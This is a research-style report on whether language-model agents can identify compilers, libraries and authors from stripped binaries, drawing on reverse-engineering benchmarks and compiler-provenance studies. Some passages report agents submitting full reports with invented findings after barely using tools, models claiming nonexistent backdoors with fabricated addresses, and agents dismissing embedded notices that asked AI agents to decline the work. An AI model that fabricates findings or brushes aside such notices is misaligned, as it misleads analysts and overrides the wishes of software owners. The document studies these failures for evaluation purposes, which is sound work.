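# Can frontier language models fingerprint software from compiled binaries without expert guidance?

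## What compilation removes from a program and what fingerprinting tries to recover

Software fingerprinting means working out, from a compiled program alone, which compiler built it, which libraries it contains and who wrote it. A compiled program, or binary, is a file of machine code, and most people who buy, run or investigate software get only the binary. Programmers work in source code, which has names, comments and a layout that a person can follow. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor and drops most of what made it readable. Reverse engineering is the broader task of recovering a program's structure and behaviour from the binary. In fingerprinting, an analyst looks for traces of where the program came from, and can sometimes find them without understanding what the program does.

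Both jobs have traditionally needed a specialist. Language models can now run the specialist's tools themselves. How well they can fingerprint software depends first on what information remains in the binary.

### From source code to a stripped binary

The example here is a small, imaginary C program that creates a blank bitmap image, prints a message and compresses the image with zlib, a widely used compression library. Its central function, `bmp_create`, comes from an example in *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023). The function takes an image `pb`, a width `w` and a height `h`. It stores the width and height in the image's fields, rounds up the length of each row with a macro (a shorthand that expands into longer code) named `ALIGN`, and reserves memory with the standard function `malloc`.

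*Binaries and processes*, in the GCC Newbies Guide, explains that the `gcc` command a programmer types is a small driver that calls other programs in turn. This is why analysts speak of a toolchain, meaning the compiler, the linker, their versions and their settings. The manual for GCC, the free compiler behind the command, lists up to four stages, always in this order: preprocessing, compilation proper, assembly and linking.

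Preprocessing pastes in shared header files, removes comments, and expands macros, replacing the name `ALIGN` with its arithmetic. Compilation proper then turns the C into assembly language, a written form of the processor's instructions. This step discards variable names and types and turns structure fields into constant memory offsets, as *Behavioral Containment* (2026) describes. For example, the field `pb->height` becomes "the number stored four bytes after this address".

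The compiler also adds information about itself. In the worked example of Infosec Institute's *Hello world*, the assembly file has an `.ident` line that writes the text "GCC: (Gentoo 4.5.4 p1.0, pie-0.4.7) 4.5.4" into the output. An analyst who finds such text intact can read from it the compiler, its exact version and the Linux distribution that packaged it.

How much of the programmer's structure survives depends on the optimisation level, a setting that controls how much the compiler changes the code to make it faster or smaller. An optimising compiler copies short functions into the functions that call them (inlining), merges identical code, moves calculations around and deletes code that can never run. If the image program calls `bmp_create` from a single place, the function may no longer exist separately in the binary. *REFORGE* (Koller and Schmidt, 2026) compiled 15 small C programs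 at four optimisation levels and could still evaluate 220 functions at the lowest level but only 132 at the highest. Optimisation makes the programmer's design harder to recover, but it can partly help identify the compiler, because the changes depend on which compiler was used and with which setting.

Assembly produces an object file of machine code and removes little further information. Linking then joins the object files into one executable, and a library such as zlib can be linked dynamically or statically. With dynamic linking, the executable holds only the library's name, and the operating system's loader fetches the library when the program starts. On Linux, the name is stored in an entry labelled `DT_NEEDED`, according to *elf(5)*, the manual page for the ELF file format that Linux programs use. With static linking, the linker copies zlib's code into the program itself. Yu, Hu and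 colleagues (2026) point out in *RelicBOM* that a C or C++ library linked this way leaves no structural marker. Its instructions sit among the program's own with no boundary between them. Text in the executable may still identify the library, since zlib's source contains a copyright line with a version number, which the linker normally copies too. Some newer toolchains record more. For example, programs built with Go's standard command since version 1.18 carry a list of their modules and versions.

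The last step is stripping, which removes the symbol table and any debugging information. The symbol table pairs names with the addresses of functions and global variables, and debugging information ties machine code to individual lines of source. The program runs without either. *SK2Decompile* (2025) describes removing both as standard practice, and *Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries* (2023) gives smaller files and protection of the vendor's intellectual property as the commercial reasons. The usual tool is `strip`. A full strip removes the name `bmp_create` from the file, while a milder option, documented in *strip(1)*, deletes only the debugging symbols.

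The binary keeps what the program needs to run, plus some leftovers. It keeps the instructions and the constants, including text strings such as the message that the program prints. It also keeps the names of dynamically linked libraries and of the functions the program calls in them, because the loader uses those names. The name `malloc` therefore survives in an ordinary stripped binary, although it would disappear if the standard C library were linked into the file. The compiler's `.ident` text usually ends up in a section named `.comment`, which the loader does not use. A builder can delete that section, so only some binaries still have it.

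Data that survive compilation can be misread. Yu and colleagues give the example of `GLIBC_2.14`, a label that many Linux programs carry. It marks the oldest version of the C library that the program can run with. It does not identify the version installed on any machine or show that the file contains the C library's code.

### Turning machine code back into something readable

A disassembler converts machine code back into assembly language, instruction by instruction. A decompiler goes further and produces approximate C. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of source-code recovery, set out how classical decompilers such as Ghidra (free) and Hex-Rays (commercial) do it. The tool disassembles the code, lifts the instructions into an intermediate form that is easier to analyse, traces how data and control move through each function, and then uses rules of thumb to guess types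 and rebuild loops and conditions. The result for `bmp_create` looks like this:

| In the source | In the decompiled, stripped binary |
|---|---|
| `bmp_create` | `sub_401580` |
| `pb`, `w`, `h` | `a1`, `a2`, `a3` |
| `pb->height = abs(h)` | `*(int *)(a1 + 4) = abs32(a3)` |
| `ALIGN(pb->width*3,4)` | `4 * (3 * (*(int *)a1 + 1) / 4)` |
| `malloc` | `malloc` |

The names on the right are placeholders that the decompiler made up from addresses and positions. A patient reader can still work out what the code does, but most of what the programmer intended is lost. The output gets worse with heavy optimisation, unusual conventions for passing values between functions, and deliberate obfuscation, which makes a binary harder to analyse without changing its behaviour. Better decompilers will not fully solve this problem. Kohli and colleagues stress that compilation is many-to-one, meaning that different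 source programs can yield the same machine code, so nobody can recover the original with certainty.

Decompiled code has another drawback for fingerprinting. *Behavioral Containment* notes that it is convenient because binaries for different processors all come out in the same C-like form. But a form that hides differences between processors probably also hides some of the differences between compilers, which analysts use to identify the toolchain. Plain disassembly may be better for that purpose.

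### Toolchain, library, author

The toolchain is the most clearly defined target of fingerprinting. Most researchers use the term to mean the compiler's family, version and optimisation level, according to *Revisiting Lightweight Compiler Provenance Recovery on ARM Binaries* (2023). A buyer of closed-source software can use this information to judge what correctness guarantees the program inherits from its compiler.

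Identifying libraries has the most obvious everyday use. An auditor who receives the firmware of a network appliance typically has only the binaries, but needs a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the software's components and their versions. The version matters as much as the name because a known security flaw usually affects only some releases of a library.

Authorship attribution tries to identify the programmer or group who wrote a program. An investigator might use it to check whether the same person wrote two pieces of malware. *SoK* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a review of language models in reverse engineering, classes it with exploratory work such as finding unknown vulnerabilities, not with the routine tasks that people hope to speed up.

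These targets leave different amounts of evidence in a binary. A compiler leaves traces in every function it translates. A statically linked library is a large block of code that also appears in other programs, so it can be compared with those copies. An author's habits reach the binary only through the compiler, and many of them show in names, comments and layout, which the compiler and `strip` discard.

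### Closed questions, open questions and how to score them

A closed question, such as "Which of GCC, Clang and Microsoft's compiler built this file?", gives the model a list of answers. A model that guesses at random will be right about a third of the time, unless a fourth compiler built the file, in which case every listed answer is wrong. An open question, such as "What built this file?", requires the model to come up with a name itself or answer "unknown", and the name it gives may be plausible but false.

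Many tools that seem open-ended are closed, because they compare a binary with a reference database of known libraries or versions and can report only what the database contains. Yu and colleagues cite LibDB, a detector that reports the closest version in its database when the true one is missing. Their own tool uses a language model in two passes, one guided by a product catalogue and one open-ended.

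An open-ended question should allow "unknown" as an answer, because sometimes the evidence is absent. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier count of 1,405 open-source library versions, only 42.5% of which contained any text stating the version. For the rest, a model that always gives a version number has to infer it from the code or make it up.

Precision and recall together make such behaviour visible. Precision is the share of the names a tool gives that are correct, and recall is the share of the libraries present that it names correctly. Suppose ten binaries each contain one library, and a tool names a library for five of them, gets four right, and answers "unknown" for the other five. Its precision is 4 out of 5, or 80%, and its recall is 4 out of 10, or 40%. If the tool can't answer "unknown" and guesses on the remaining five, getting one right, its recall rises to 50% and its precision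 falls to 50%. The two are always equal when each file has one right answer and the tool must give one answer per file, so people usually report a single figure, accuracy.

Which version of the tool is better depends on who is using it. Someone searching for every copy of a dangerous library may accept the extra wrong names, but an auditor who has to sign the SBOM probably will not. If some of the ten files had contained no library, wrongly naming one in those files would have lowered precision without changing recall. A test that uses only files containing libraries therefore overstates the precision of a tool that guesses freely.

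### How an agent works on a binary

A language model on its own can only respond to the text it is given. An agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop and decides each next step itself. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how this loop works in reverse engineering. The model calls a tool, for instance to decompile a function, observes the result, updates its understanding, and repeats until it submits an answer or runs out of budget. The software that passes calls and results between the model and its tools is the harness. Like a human analyst, the agent has to form, test and revise conjectures about the code.

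On the stripped image program, the agent might first list the text strings and find a copyright line naming zlib and a version. This doesn't establish that the program contains zlib, since a binary can also contain the names of libraries it loads, tools it starts or products it works with. So the agent checks the loader's list of libraries. Zlib is not on it, which suggests that the code is inside the file. The agent then decompiles a few of the nameless functions, looking for the constants and steps of zlib's compression method. If it finds them, it records the library, the version and the evidence for each. If it finds the code but no version text, it should record the library and mark the version "unknown".

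Agents read programs in pieces partly because some are too long to read at once. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared the length of 4,000 real binaries with the capacity of a model that can hold a million tokens (word fragments) at once. Depending on the group of binaries, between 1.9% and 39.1% were too long even in decompiled form, and disassembly takes roughly twice the space. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (Radey, West and Fawaz, 2026) found that every agent system it examined decompiles its binaries, which is static analysis because the program isn't run. Some also run the program under a debugger, which is dynamic analysis. The traces in the image program are all in the file, so static analysis would reach them.

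Doria and colleagues also logged what nine models did with IDA Pro, a commercial disassembler and decompiler, on two reverse-engineering challenges. The leading commercial models used 31.4% of their tool calls to decompile code, while agents in runs that scored zero used 33.7% of theirs to fetch strings. This contrast doesn't carry over directly to fingerprinting, because the challenges tested whether a model understood a program. Strings are a poor substitute for code in that task, but a single string can be enough to identify a library. Names of any kind seem to matter a great deal to agents. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) found that stripping names from binaries hurt agents' performance far more than optimisation or static linking did, though this was again on tests of general reverse engineering.

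### Four kinds of expert help

Researchers can describe a model as unaided even when they have given it a lot of help. There are four kinds of help to distinguish, because they may withhold one and supply the rest.

Before any analysis, someone decides what to ask the model, what background to supply and whether to suggest an approach. Doria and colleagues gave their models a description of each challenge but no strategy. A closed question also gives the model a lot of help, because whoever wrote the list of possible answers has already ruled out nearly all the alternatives.

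Setting up tools means installing the decompiler, connecting it to the model and providing a safe place to work. Benkraouda and colleagues kept the toolset identical across all their runs while they varied the model and the prompt. That is a sound way to compare models, but the model never had to set up the tools itself. This setup is getting easier. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) describes an open-source project that connects coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex to the reverse-engineering tools Ghidra, IDA and Hopper.

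Most people think of guidance as steering, where an expert reads the intermediate results and tells the model where to look next. But a person can be involved without steering. Radey and colleagues describe PentestGPT, a security-testing system in which a human expert carries out the model's instructions without adding any of their own.

Somebody then has to check the answer, which is the easiest kind of help to overlook because a benchmark does it automatically. Among the runs that Doria and colleagues scored at zero, 70.6% made two tool calls or fewer, yet the agents still submitted complete reports with invented findings. All of those runs came from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Fixed rules can do some of the checking. For example, Yu and colleagues' tool reports a component only when the file's structure or text supports the model's proposal. Stronger models need checking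 too. In tests by Spence and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra almost always reached a correct solution in at least one of four attempts, but picking out the correct one remained an open problem. An investigator with an unfamiliar binary has no answer key, so if a model offers four different answers and one is right, an expert still has to choose between them.

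## How well models reverse engineer programs they have never seen

An agent has to read machine code to identify a compiler or a library, so tests of general reverse engineering give some idea of how well it will do. They are only indirect evidence, since a model might name a program's compiler without understanding the program, and even a thorough understanding might not reveal who wrote it.

### From single functions to whole programs

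*BinMetric*, a 2025 benchmark by Shang, Chen and colleagues, tested twelve models of the GPT-4 generation and earlier on 1,000 questions drawn from 20 open-source C projects, including OpenSSL, SQLite and curl. For most questions, the model saw one function, already disassembled or decompiled, and had no tools of its own. GPT-4 did best at sorting functions by type of algorithm, such as searching, hashing or encryption, getting 83.75% right against an average of 53.23% for all models. When models wrote assembly code from a description, on average fewer than 1% of the resulting programs worked.

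The scores are out of date, but the algorithm question is closer to fingerprinting than anything in the later tests. A model that labels a nameless function "cipher" has taken a first step towards spotting an encryption library. This step was easier than it could have been, because the prompt listed the possible types and all 80 functions came from one public collection of algorithms that the models may have seen in training. Shang and colleagues checked for this by searching the web for the decompiled text, which would detect a copied answer but not a model's familiarity with the original source code.

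By May 2026 researchers were testing agents with tools on complete programs. In *CrackMeBench*, David and Gervais (2026) used crackmes, small puzzle programs that accept only a certain password, file or serial number, which the solver has to work out. They generated twelve of these from templates, each with 17 to 54 lines of source code, and gave the agent five minutes and three submissions for each. GPT-5.5 solved eleven, Claude Opus 4.7 seven and Kimi K2 five. The one GPT-5.5 failed to solve was written in Rust, whose compiler adds a lot of supporting code to even a short program. No model gave a wrong answer. In every failed run the agent submitted nothing, so it either ran out of time or gave up.

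Results on small puzzles were a poor predictor of results on larger software. On SRE-Bench, which appeared three months later, the same model, GPT-5.5, fully solved 10 of 262 binaries with up to six hours for each.

### How SRE-Bench works

The results from Spence and colleagues in the previous section come from their benchmark, SRE-Bench. They first published it on 11 August 2026 and later revised the paper to add newer models. The team works at Columbia University, UC Berkeley, Tufts University, UCLA, the evaluation company Vals AI, and the AI laboratories OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic therefore co-wrote a paper that evaluates their own companies' models, while the results include no Google model. Grading is automatic, which leaves less room for favouritism than human marking would.

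The benchmark contains 19 private programs with an average of about 16,900 lines of code. Reverse engineers wrote them all from scratch so that none could have appeared in any model's training data, and spent more than 5,000 hours on the programs, graders and protections. The programs cover only five designs, each written separately in C, C++, Rust and Go (one has no Go version), so the test is narrower than one with 19 unrelated programs.

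One design is a client for an invented, encrypted network protocol. The agent has to write its own client and get as far as it can with a live server. The second is a dungeon game in which the agent must find and trigger six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play. The third is a file compressor without a decompressor, which the agent has to write. The fourth is a harmless imitation of malware, for which the agent writes a tool that removes the damage and leaves the user's own files alone. The last is firmware for a fictional microcontroller, and the agent has to take control of the device in stages. Each binary has six graded tasks of this kind. A program checks the results, so the agent gets no credit for a plausible explanation.

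Spence and colleagues compiled every program except the firmware in all eight combinations of optimisation on or off, names included or not, and static or dynamic linking. They also made eight protected versions of each of these programs, which gives 256 binaries. Two builds of each of the three firmware programs bring the total to 262 binaries, with 1,572 tasks.

The agent works in a sealed environment with Ghidra, the disassembler radare2, the debugger GDB, angr (which reasons about possible paths through a program) and several tracers, which log what a program does as it runs. It also gets some material that an analyst might have, such as a manual for the game or partial recordings of network traffic. Vals AI's public results page, *SRE Bench* (2026), notes that agents disassemble and decompile code in nearly every run, whether they do well or badly, so access to tools doesn't explain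 the differences between models.

For fingerprinting, the most important part of SRE-Bench's design is that Spence and colleagues removed recognisable clues from the programs. In an early build, the internal name of a hidden behaviour was still readable in the binary, and an agent found the trigger by searching the text. The team removed the name and added an automatic check for similar leaks. They also barred the use of any standard compression library in the compressor, and changed the constants in the network program's encryption so that no one could match them to a known method. Fingerprinting depends on such clues, so a low score on SRE-Bench is weak evidence that a model would be bad at it.

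The team ran the benchmark under two sets of conditions. In the public setting, eight models ran with their usual safeguards in the same simple harness, at their highest reasoning effort, with at most 500 steps and six hours per binary. In the internal setting, three OpenAI models ran in Codex and two Anthropic models ran in Claude Code, without safeguards against cyber misuse or a budget limit. Customers can't get the models in that form. At the usual token prices, the internal runs would have cost about $566,000.

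### Scores in the public setting

| Model | Mean score (of 6) | Binaries fully solved | Binaries with no credit | Cost per binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.55 | 149 of 181 (82.3%) | 3.9% | $13.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.69 | 80 of 254 (31.5%) | 16.1% | $42.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.58 | 60 of 223 (26.9%) | 43.0% | $34.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.91 | 32 of 256 (12.5%) | 46.1% | $23.60 |
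| GPT-5.5 | 1.02 | 10 of 262 (3.8%) | 56.5% | $17.80 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.85 | 2 of 262 (0.8%) | 63.4% | $0.50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.45 | 2 of 218 (0.9%) | 73.4% | $13.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.21 | 0 of 262 (0.0%) | 82.8% | $26.60 |

Cost doesn't explain the large gap between first and last place. GLM-5.2 cost about twice as much per binary as GPT-6 Astra and fully solved none. The top score has also risen quickly. In the first version of the paper, which Columbia DAPLab's project page still reflects, the best of five models scored 61.4% and the task looked "far from solved". GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 92.4%.

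That figure probably overstates GPT-6 Astra's performance slightly. The averages leave out runs that produced nothing to grade, either because the model refused or ran out of room for text. GPT-6 Astra's missing runs include every game and every firmware binary. Games were its weakest area in the internal setting, where it fully solved about 68% of them per attempt, compared with at least 88% for every other kind of program. Vals AI counts missing runs as zero, which is why GPT-5.6 Sol has a perfect 6.00 for firmware in the paper but 5.00 on the public page.

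Scores also depend on how strict the grader is. Most models did worst on the malware imitation, where Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 0.19 out of 6 and Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.34. To earn a point there, a clean-up tool has to remove one type of damage completely, stop it from coming back and preserve the harmless files around it. A tool that alters any file that was there before the infection gets zero for the whole binary, so an agent could understand most of the program and still score nothing.

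### Longer runs without safeguards

The internal results use a stricter measure, counting a binary as solved only if the agent completes all six of its tasks. Pass@1 is the share of binaries solved in one attempt, and pass@4 the share solved in at least one of four. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra reached 88.0% pass@1 and 99.2% pass@4, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 82.1% and 98.1%. The other three models scored much lower: GPT-5.6 Cyber reached 56.8% and 72.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 55.8% and 68.7%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 53.9% and 61.8%. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, both from September 2026, are the newest models with SRE-Bench scores, and no results for their successors seem to be public.

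OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the same results for the model as the share of "tasks" solved, but they are shares of whole binaries, which is more impressive. The post also lists 12.5% for Claude Opus 5 beside GPT-6 Astra's 88.0%. The comparison isn't fair, because the 12.5% matches Opus 5's result in the public setting, which had safeguards, a step limit and a different harness. Opus 5.5, tested under conditions much closer to GPT-6 Astra's, scored within six points of it.

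GPT-5.6 Sol's results depended heavily on test conditions. It fully solved 31.5% of graded binaries in public testing and 55.8% per attempt in internal testing. The harness, limits and safeguards all differed between the two, so their separate effects are unknown. Reasoning effort made an even larger difference, with Sol's pass@1 rising from 5.8% at medium effort to 55.8% at maximum. GPT-6 Astra reached 52.3% at its lowest setting, with less than a tenth as much text per attempt as Sol used at its highest. Testing a model at a modest setting, on fingerprinting or any other task, could easily understate what it can do.

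### What makes a binary harder

Optimisation and static linking, which give human analysts the most trouble, made almost no difference to the four strongest models in the public setting. Weaker models lost between 17% and 41% of their score to optimisation. Stripping the names lowered their scores more, by 50% to 71% for the four weakest. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 lost 10% to 15%. GPT-6 Astra's average hardly moved (5.39 against 5.36), so at least on this test, the best model no longer shows the dependence on names that researchers saw in earlier agents.

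It is less clear why optimising the code made little difference to performance. DAPLab took this as a sign that agents match patterns instead of reasoning about what the code means. But optimisation would also make little difference to a model that reasoned very well, and the revised results make this explanation more plausible for GPT-6 Astra. Neither explanation settles much about whether models can identify toolchains, because a model could do equally well on optimised and unoptimised code without being able to tell them apart.

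The scores on statically linked binaries are more suggestive, because these binaries mix library code with the program's own. The agents may recognise the library code and skip it, which would be a good sign for library identification, but the scores are also consistent with agents going straight to the functions they need and never looking at the rest.

The source language also affected scores, though less than the type of program did. Most models did better on C than on Rust or Go. Spence and colleagues attribute this partly to decompilers, which produce C-like output, and partly to training data. GPT-6 Astra was again the exception, with its highest score on Go and its lowest on C.

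Protection had the largest effect. The team's protections encrypt a program piece by piece, decrypt each piece only when it runs, and tie the decryption keys to checks for debuggers and tampering. In some versions, part of the key comes from a server. Among otherwise identical builds, protection cut GPT-5.6 Sol's mean score from 4.69 to 2.50 and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra's score fell by only 0.10. The cost per point rose about 1.5-fold for GPT-6 Astra, 3.4-fold for GPT-5.6 Sol, and between 9- and 35-fold for weaker models.

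Most of Fable's drop on protected binaries probably came from the conditions of the public runs. OpenAI describes Mythos as Fable with fewer safeguards. In the internal setting, Mythos 5.1 had its maker's harness, no budget limit and no safeguards, and it did almost as well on protected binaries as on unprotected ones. It fully solved 53.9% of unprotected binaries per attempt and between 50.0% and 53.1% of protected ones, depending on the type of protection.

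The team also placed notices in some binaries to request that AI agents decline the job. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 dismissed the notices in a single reasoning step, and in one configuration the notice helped the agent find the protected code. The team has since switched the notices off.

### Right and wrong answers from the same model

GPT-6 Astra solved 260 of the 262 binaries in at least one of four attempts, for a pass@4 of 99.2%. It solved 191 of them in all four attempts. Of the other 69, it solved 13 once, 23 twice, and 33 three times, so picking one of its four answers at random for each of those 69 would give the right answer about 57% of the time. Spence and colleagues didn't test whether the model could pick the right answer more often than that.

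An analyst can sometimes check an answer directly, for example by testing whether a decompressor restores a known file. A claim such as "the compiler was GCC 12" can't be tested this way without a comparable binary of known origin, so choosing the right answer may well be harder in fingerprinting than in reverse engineering.

The wording of the prompt also affected results. When the team added one sentence in the internal runs explaining how the grader would judge a malware clean-up, Opus 5.5's pass@1 rose from 76.3% to 82.1%, while Mythos 5.1's barely changed (53.3% to 53.9%). These averages cover all 262 binaries, of which only 64 are malware. If the added sentence affected only those, Opus 5.5's pass@1 on them rose by roughly 24 percentage points.

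The clarifying sentence in the prompt told the model what counted as finished, but didn't help it read machine code. Even these runs therefore had some expert help before the analysis began. The clarification also makes the ranking harder to interpret, because the headline figure for Opus 5.5 comes from the clarified prompt, and the paper doesn't compare GPT-6 Astra's results with and without it.

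### Recognising code and analysing it

Spence and colleagues wrote private programs because they suspected that models do well on public ones by remembering them. To test this, they gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 three compressors, each in the same eight unprotected builds. The first was a new program of about 1,100 lines. The second was gzip, which is widely deployed, with about 200 lines changed. The third was the full-size private compressor from SRE-Bench.

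| Program | Model | Mean score (of 6) | Builds solved | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, private | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.00 | 8 of 8 | $0.90 | 4.5 |
| Small, private | GPT-5.5 | 6.00 | 8 of 8 | $1.60 | 7.0 |
| Changed gzip | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.00 | 8 of 8 | $2.19 | 9.9 |
| Changed gzip | GPT-5.5 | 6.00 | 8 of 8 | $2.78 | 10.8 |
| Full-size, private | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.62 | 7 of 8 | $31.45 | 94.6 |
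| Full-size, private | GPT-5.5 | 3.75 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 | 97.4 |

Both models solved the modified gzip every time, in about ten minutes and for $2 to $3. The private compressor took about an hour and a half and cost $24 to $31, and GPT-5.5 failed on most builds of it. Spence and colleagues conclude that a large program made mostly of public code can be as easy to reverse engineer as a tiny private one, because the model recognises the public code and needs to analyse only the changes.

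This is probably right, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of recognizing a program from the effect of its complexity. The private compressor combines six altered compression methods with error correction and optional encryption, so it is probably harder to reverse engineer than gzip, whether or not it is familiar. A cleaner test would have included a private program as complex as gzip. The costs alone also don't show whether either model identified the program as gzip.

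If recognition does explain the result, it makes the score a poor measure of reverse engineering but would be useful for identifying libraries. This is an inference that SRE-Bench didn't test. A model that recognises gzip has taken a shortcut, so its score no longer shows how it would handle an unknown program. But an auditor who wants to know which public components are inside a router's firmware could use a model that spots them from memory in ten minutes. A benchmark that controls better for contamination can reveal less about a model's ability to recognise public code.

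An auditor would need to do more than recognise the program, however. Knowing that a program is a form of gzip is enough to start writing a decompressor, but a software bill of materials also needs the version, and neighbouring releases of a library can differ by less than the 200 lines that the team changed. The auditor would also want to know what was changed, since a modified copy may lack a security fix or contain malicious code.

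Public availability doesn't guarantee that a model will recognize a program either. David and Gervais also tested their three models on eight crackmes from public websites, where comments and written solutions may be available. The models did worse on these than on the freshly generated puzzles. GPT-5.5 solved three, Opus 4.7 two and Kimi K2 one. The comparison isn't clean, because the public puzzles were mostly larger and more complicated, and five minutes is a short time limit. But a model would plausibly recognize gzip, which is everywhere, more easily than a hobbyist's puzzle with a few pages of discussion. The same is probably true of libraries, with zlib easier to recognize than a vendor's obscure driver code.

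### When a familiar program misleads

Recognition can also make a model less careful. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) present BinaryAudit, a benchmark from February 2026. They added backdoors, meaning hidden ways for an attacker to get in, to familiar open-source network software, such as the web server lighttpd and the network server dnsmasq. They then compiled the programs and asked agents to find the start address of the malicious function. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the time, succeeded on 49% of the tasks, compared with 44% for Gemini 3 Pro and 37% for Claude Opus 4.5. A skilled human could have found these backdoors fairly easily.

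In one successful case, Opus 4.5 found the backdoor in lighttpd within five minutes. Its first searches for suspicious text found nothing. It then listed the system functions that each of the program's 26 libraries used, and noticed that one library used `popen`, which runs shell commands. It traced the call to a function named `li_check_debug_header`, decompiled it, and saw that it ran whatever command arrived in an undocumented part of a web request. The library still contained the function's name, which the model gave as one reason for suspicion.

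The team had added seven lines to dnsmasq that run any command contained in a certain kind of network message. Opus 4.6 found the text `/bin/sh`, followed it to the right function and saw the call that starts a shell. But it wrongly dismissed the call as harmless, since dnsmasq has a legitimate feature that runs scripts, and it never checked where the command came from.

The same run might have counted as a success on a fingerprinting test. The program was dnsmasq, and a bill of materials listing it would have been correct, but the auditor could not have learned from it that this copy was dangerous. Identifying a library and detecting tampering are separate tasks, and a model that is good at identifying libraries may judge too quickly whether one has been tampered with.

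Tool quality also limited this benchmark. Grabowski and colleagues left out Go programs after Ghidra took 40 minutes to load a 50 MB web server and still gave incorrect output. The commercial tool IDA Pro loaded it properly in five minutes. Seven months later, GPT-6 Astra used Ghidra and radare2 and scored higher on Go than on any other language in SRE-Bench. Poor free tools therefore no longer rule out good results, although the SRE-Bench programs are probably much smaller than that web server.

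### False alarms on clean programs

Unlike the other benchmarks, BinaryAudit includes some programs with nothing to find. Models reported nonexistent backdoors or other nonexistent problems in these clean binaries 28% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, claimed that one server would execute whatever text a user supplied for a caching option. In the source code, the server reads the option as a number and never executes it. Gemini's report cited memory offsets and a function address, so a reader without the source code would have had trouble dismissing it.

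Results vary widely between models. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the benchmark's results page, covers 33 tasks and 26 models, the latest from early 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors and raised false alarms on 17% of the clean binaries. GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% with no false alarms at its highest effort setting, but only 9% of the backdoors at its ordinary setting.

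A model can also have a low false alarm rate because it rarely reports anything. On the clean program in Quesma's *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative2*, eleven of fourteen models never raised an alarm. One of them, GPT-5, found only 2% of the real backdoors elsewhere in the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2.5 raised a false alarm on the clean program every time.

Even a modest false-positive rate is a serious problem when most files are clean. Suppose one program in 1,000 contains a backdoor. A model with Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures would have about an even chance of catching it, and would also flag about 170 clean programs. Grabowski and colleagues would call such a tool practical only if its false-positive rate were below 0.001%. A benchmark with 33 tasks is too small to demonstrate a rate close to that, even for a model that raises no false alarms. The tested models are also well behind the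 current ones, so these percentages don't show how GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5 would perform.

The comparable error in fingerprinting would be naming a library that isn't in the file, or an author who never touched it. None of these benchmarks measures how often that happens, because nobody asked the models for such names, although the people who compiled the binaries knew, or could have looked up, which compiler and libraries they used. SRE-Bench deliberately varies the optimisation and linking, and the games written in different languages use different graphics libraries. Its agents had to write decompressors, trigger hidden behaviours and clean up after malware, but they never had to name a compiler, a library or an author.

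## Identifying the compiler and its settings

Researchers call a binary's compiler family, version and optimisation level its compiler provenance. Some binaries contain part of this information as text that anyone who knows where to look can read. In others, only the machine code is left. For these, researchers have mostly used classifiers, which are programs trained on binaries of known provenance to label new ones.

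### When the file names its compiler

A Linux program may still have its `.comment` section, with a line like the Gentoo one quoted earlier. A language model can find that line without understanding machine code, because any tool that lists text strings will print it. The line usually leaves out the optimisation level, so an analyst still has to examine the instructions to identify the settings. Because the linker collects these lines from all the object files it joins, a program can contain several, including some from ready-made start-up code that the programmer never compiled.

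Programs built with Microsoft's Visual Studio contain an undocumented block of data called the Rich header. *Improving Security Tasks Using Compiler Provenance Information Recovered At the Binary-Level* (Du, Alrawi and colleagues, 2023) explains that this header lists an ID for each compiler, linker and other tool that contributed to the file. Microsoft's C and C++ compilers have separate IDs, and the header also includes the entries of any statically linked library. It can therefore show that a file mixes code from several compiler versions. Malware analysts use the header as a clue to who built a program, so malware authors have a reason to forge it.

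Compilers also add small helper functions that start and end a program. *BinProv* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that GCC adds seven of them to a C program with an empty main function. IDA Pro recognises compilers by matching code like this against known byte patterns, but its makers have to update the patterns by hand, and a slight difference in the code can prevent a match.

### What the instructions give away

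The compiler and its settings are hard to identify when none of this is available. He and colleagues give the example of a function that adds two whole numbers. At level O0 (no optimisation), GCC and Clang each produce nine instructions that copy the numbers to memory, load them again and add them. The two compilers choose different instructions and different registers (the processor's small storage slots), so an analyst could tell the results apart. At level O2, both compilers produce the same two instructions. Nothing inside the function distinguishes the compilers, although GCC moves the function to a different place in the file and Clang doesn't.

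Small differences in which instructions and registers compilers use add up over a whole program. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) measured these differences in *DIComP*, using more than 28,000 binaries from open-source projects such as PHP and nginx. They compiled the projects with five versions of GCC and seven of Clang, each at optimisation levels O0 to O3 and Os, which aims for small files. The instruction `lea`, which calculates an address, made up 5.3% of GCC's instructions and 3.1% of Clang's. The register `%rbp` accounted for 23% of all register use in unoptimised GCC code, compared with 4% to 5% at the other levels.

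O2 and O3 were much harder to tell apart. The most common instruction, `mov`, made up 31.5% of GCC's code at O2 and 31.1% at O3. O3 adds about 15 options to those in O2 in GCC and only two in Clang, and many of these affect only particular kinds of code. Some programs compile to identical code at both levels.

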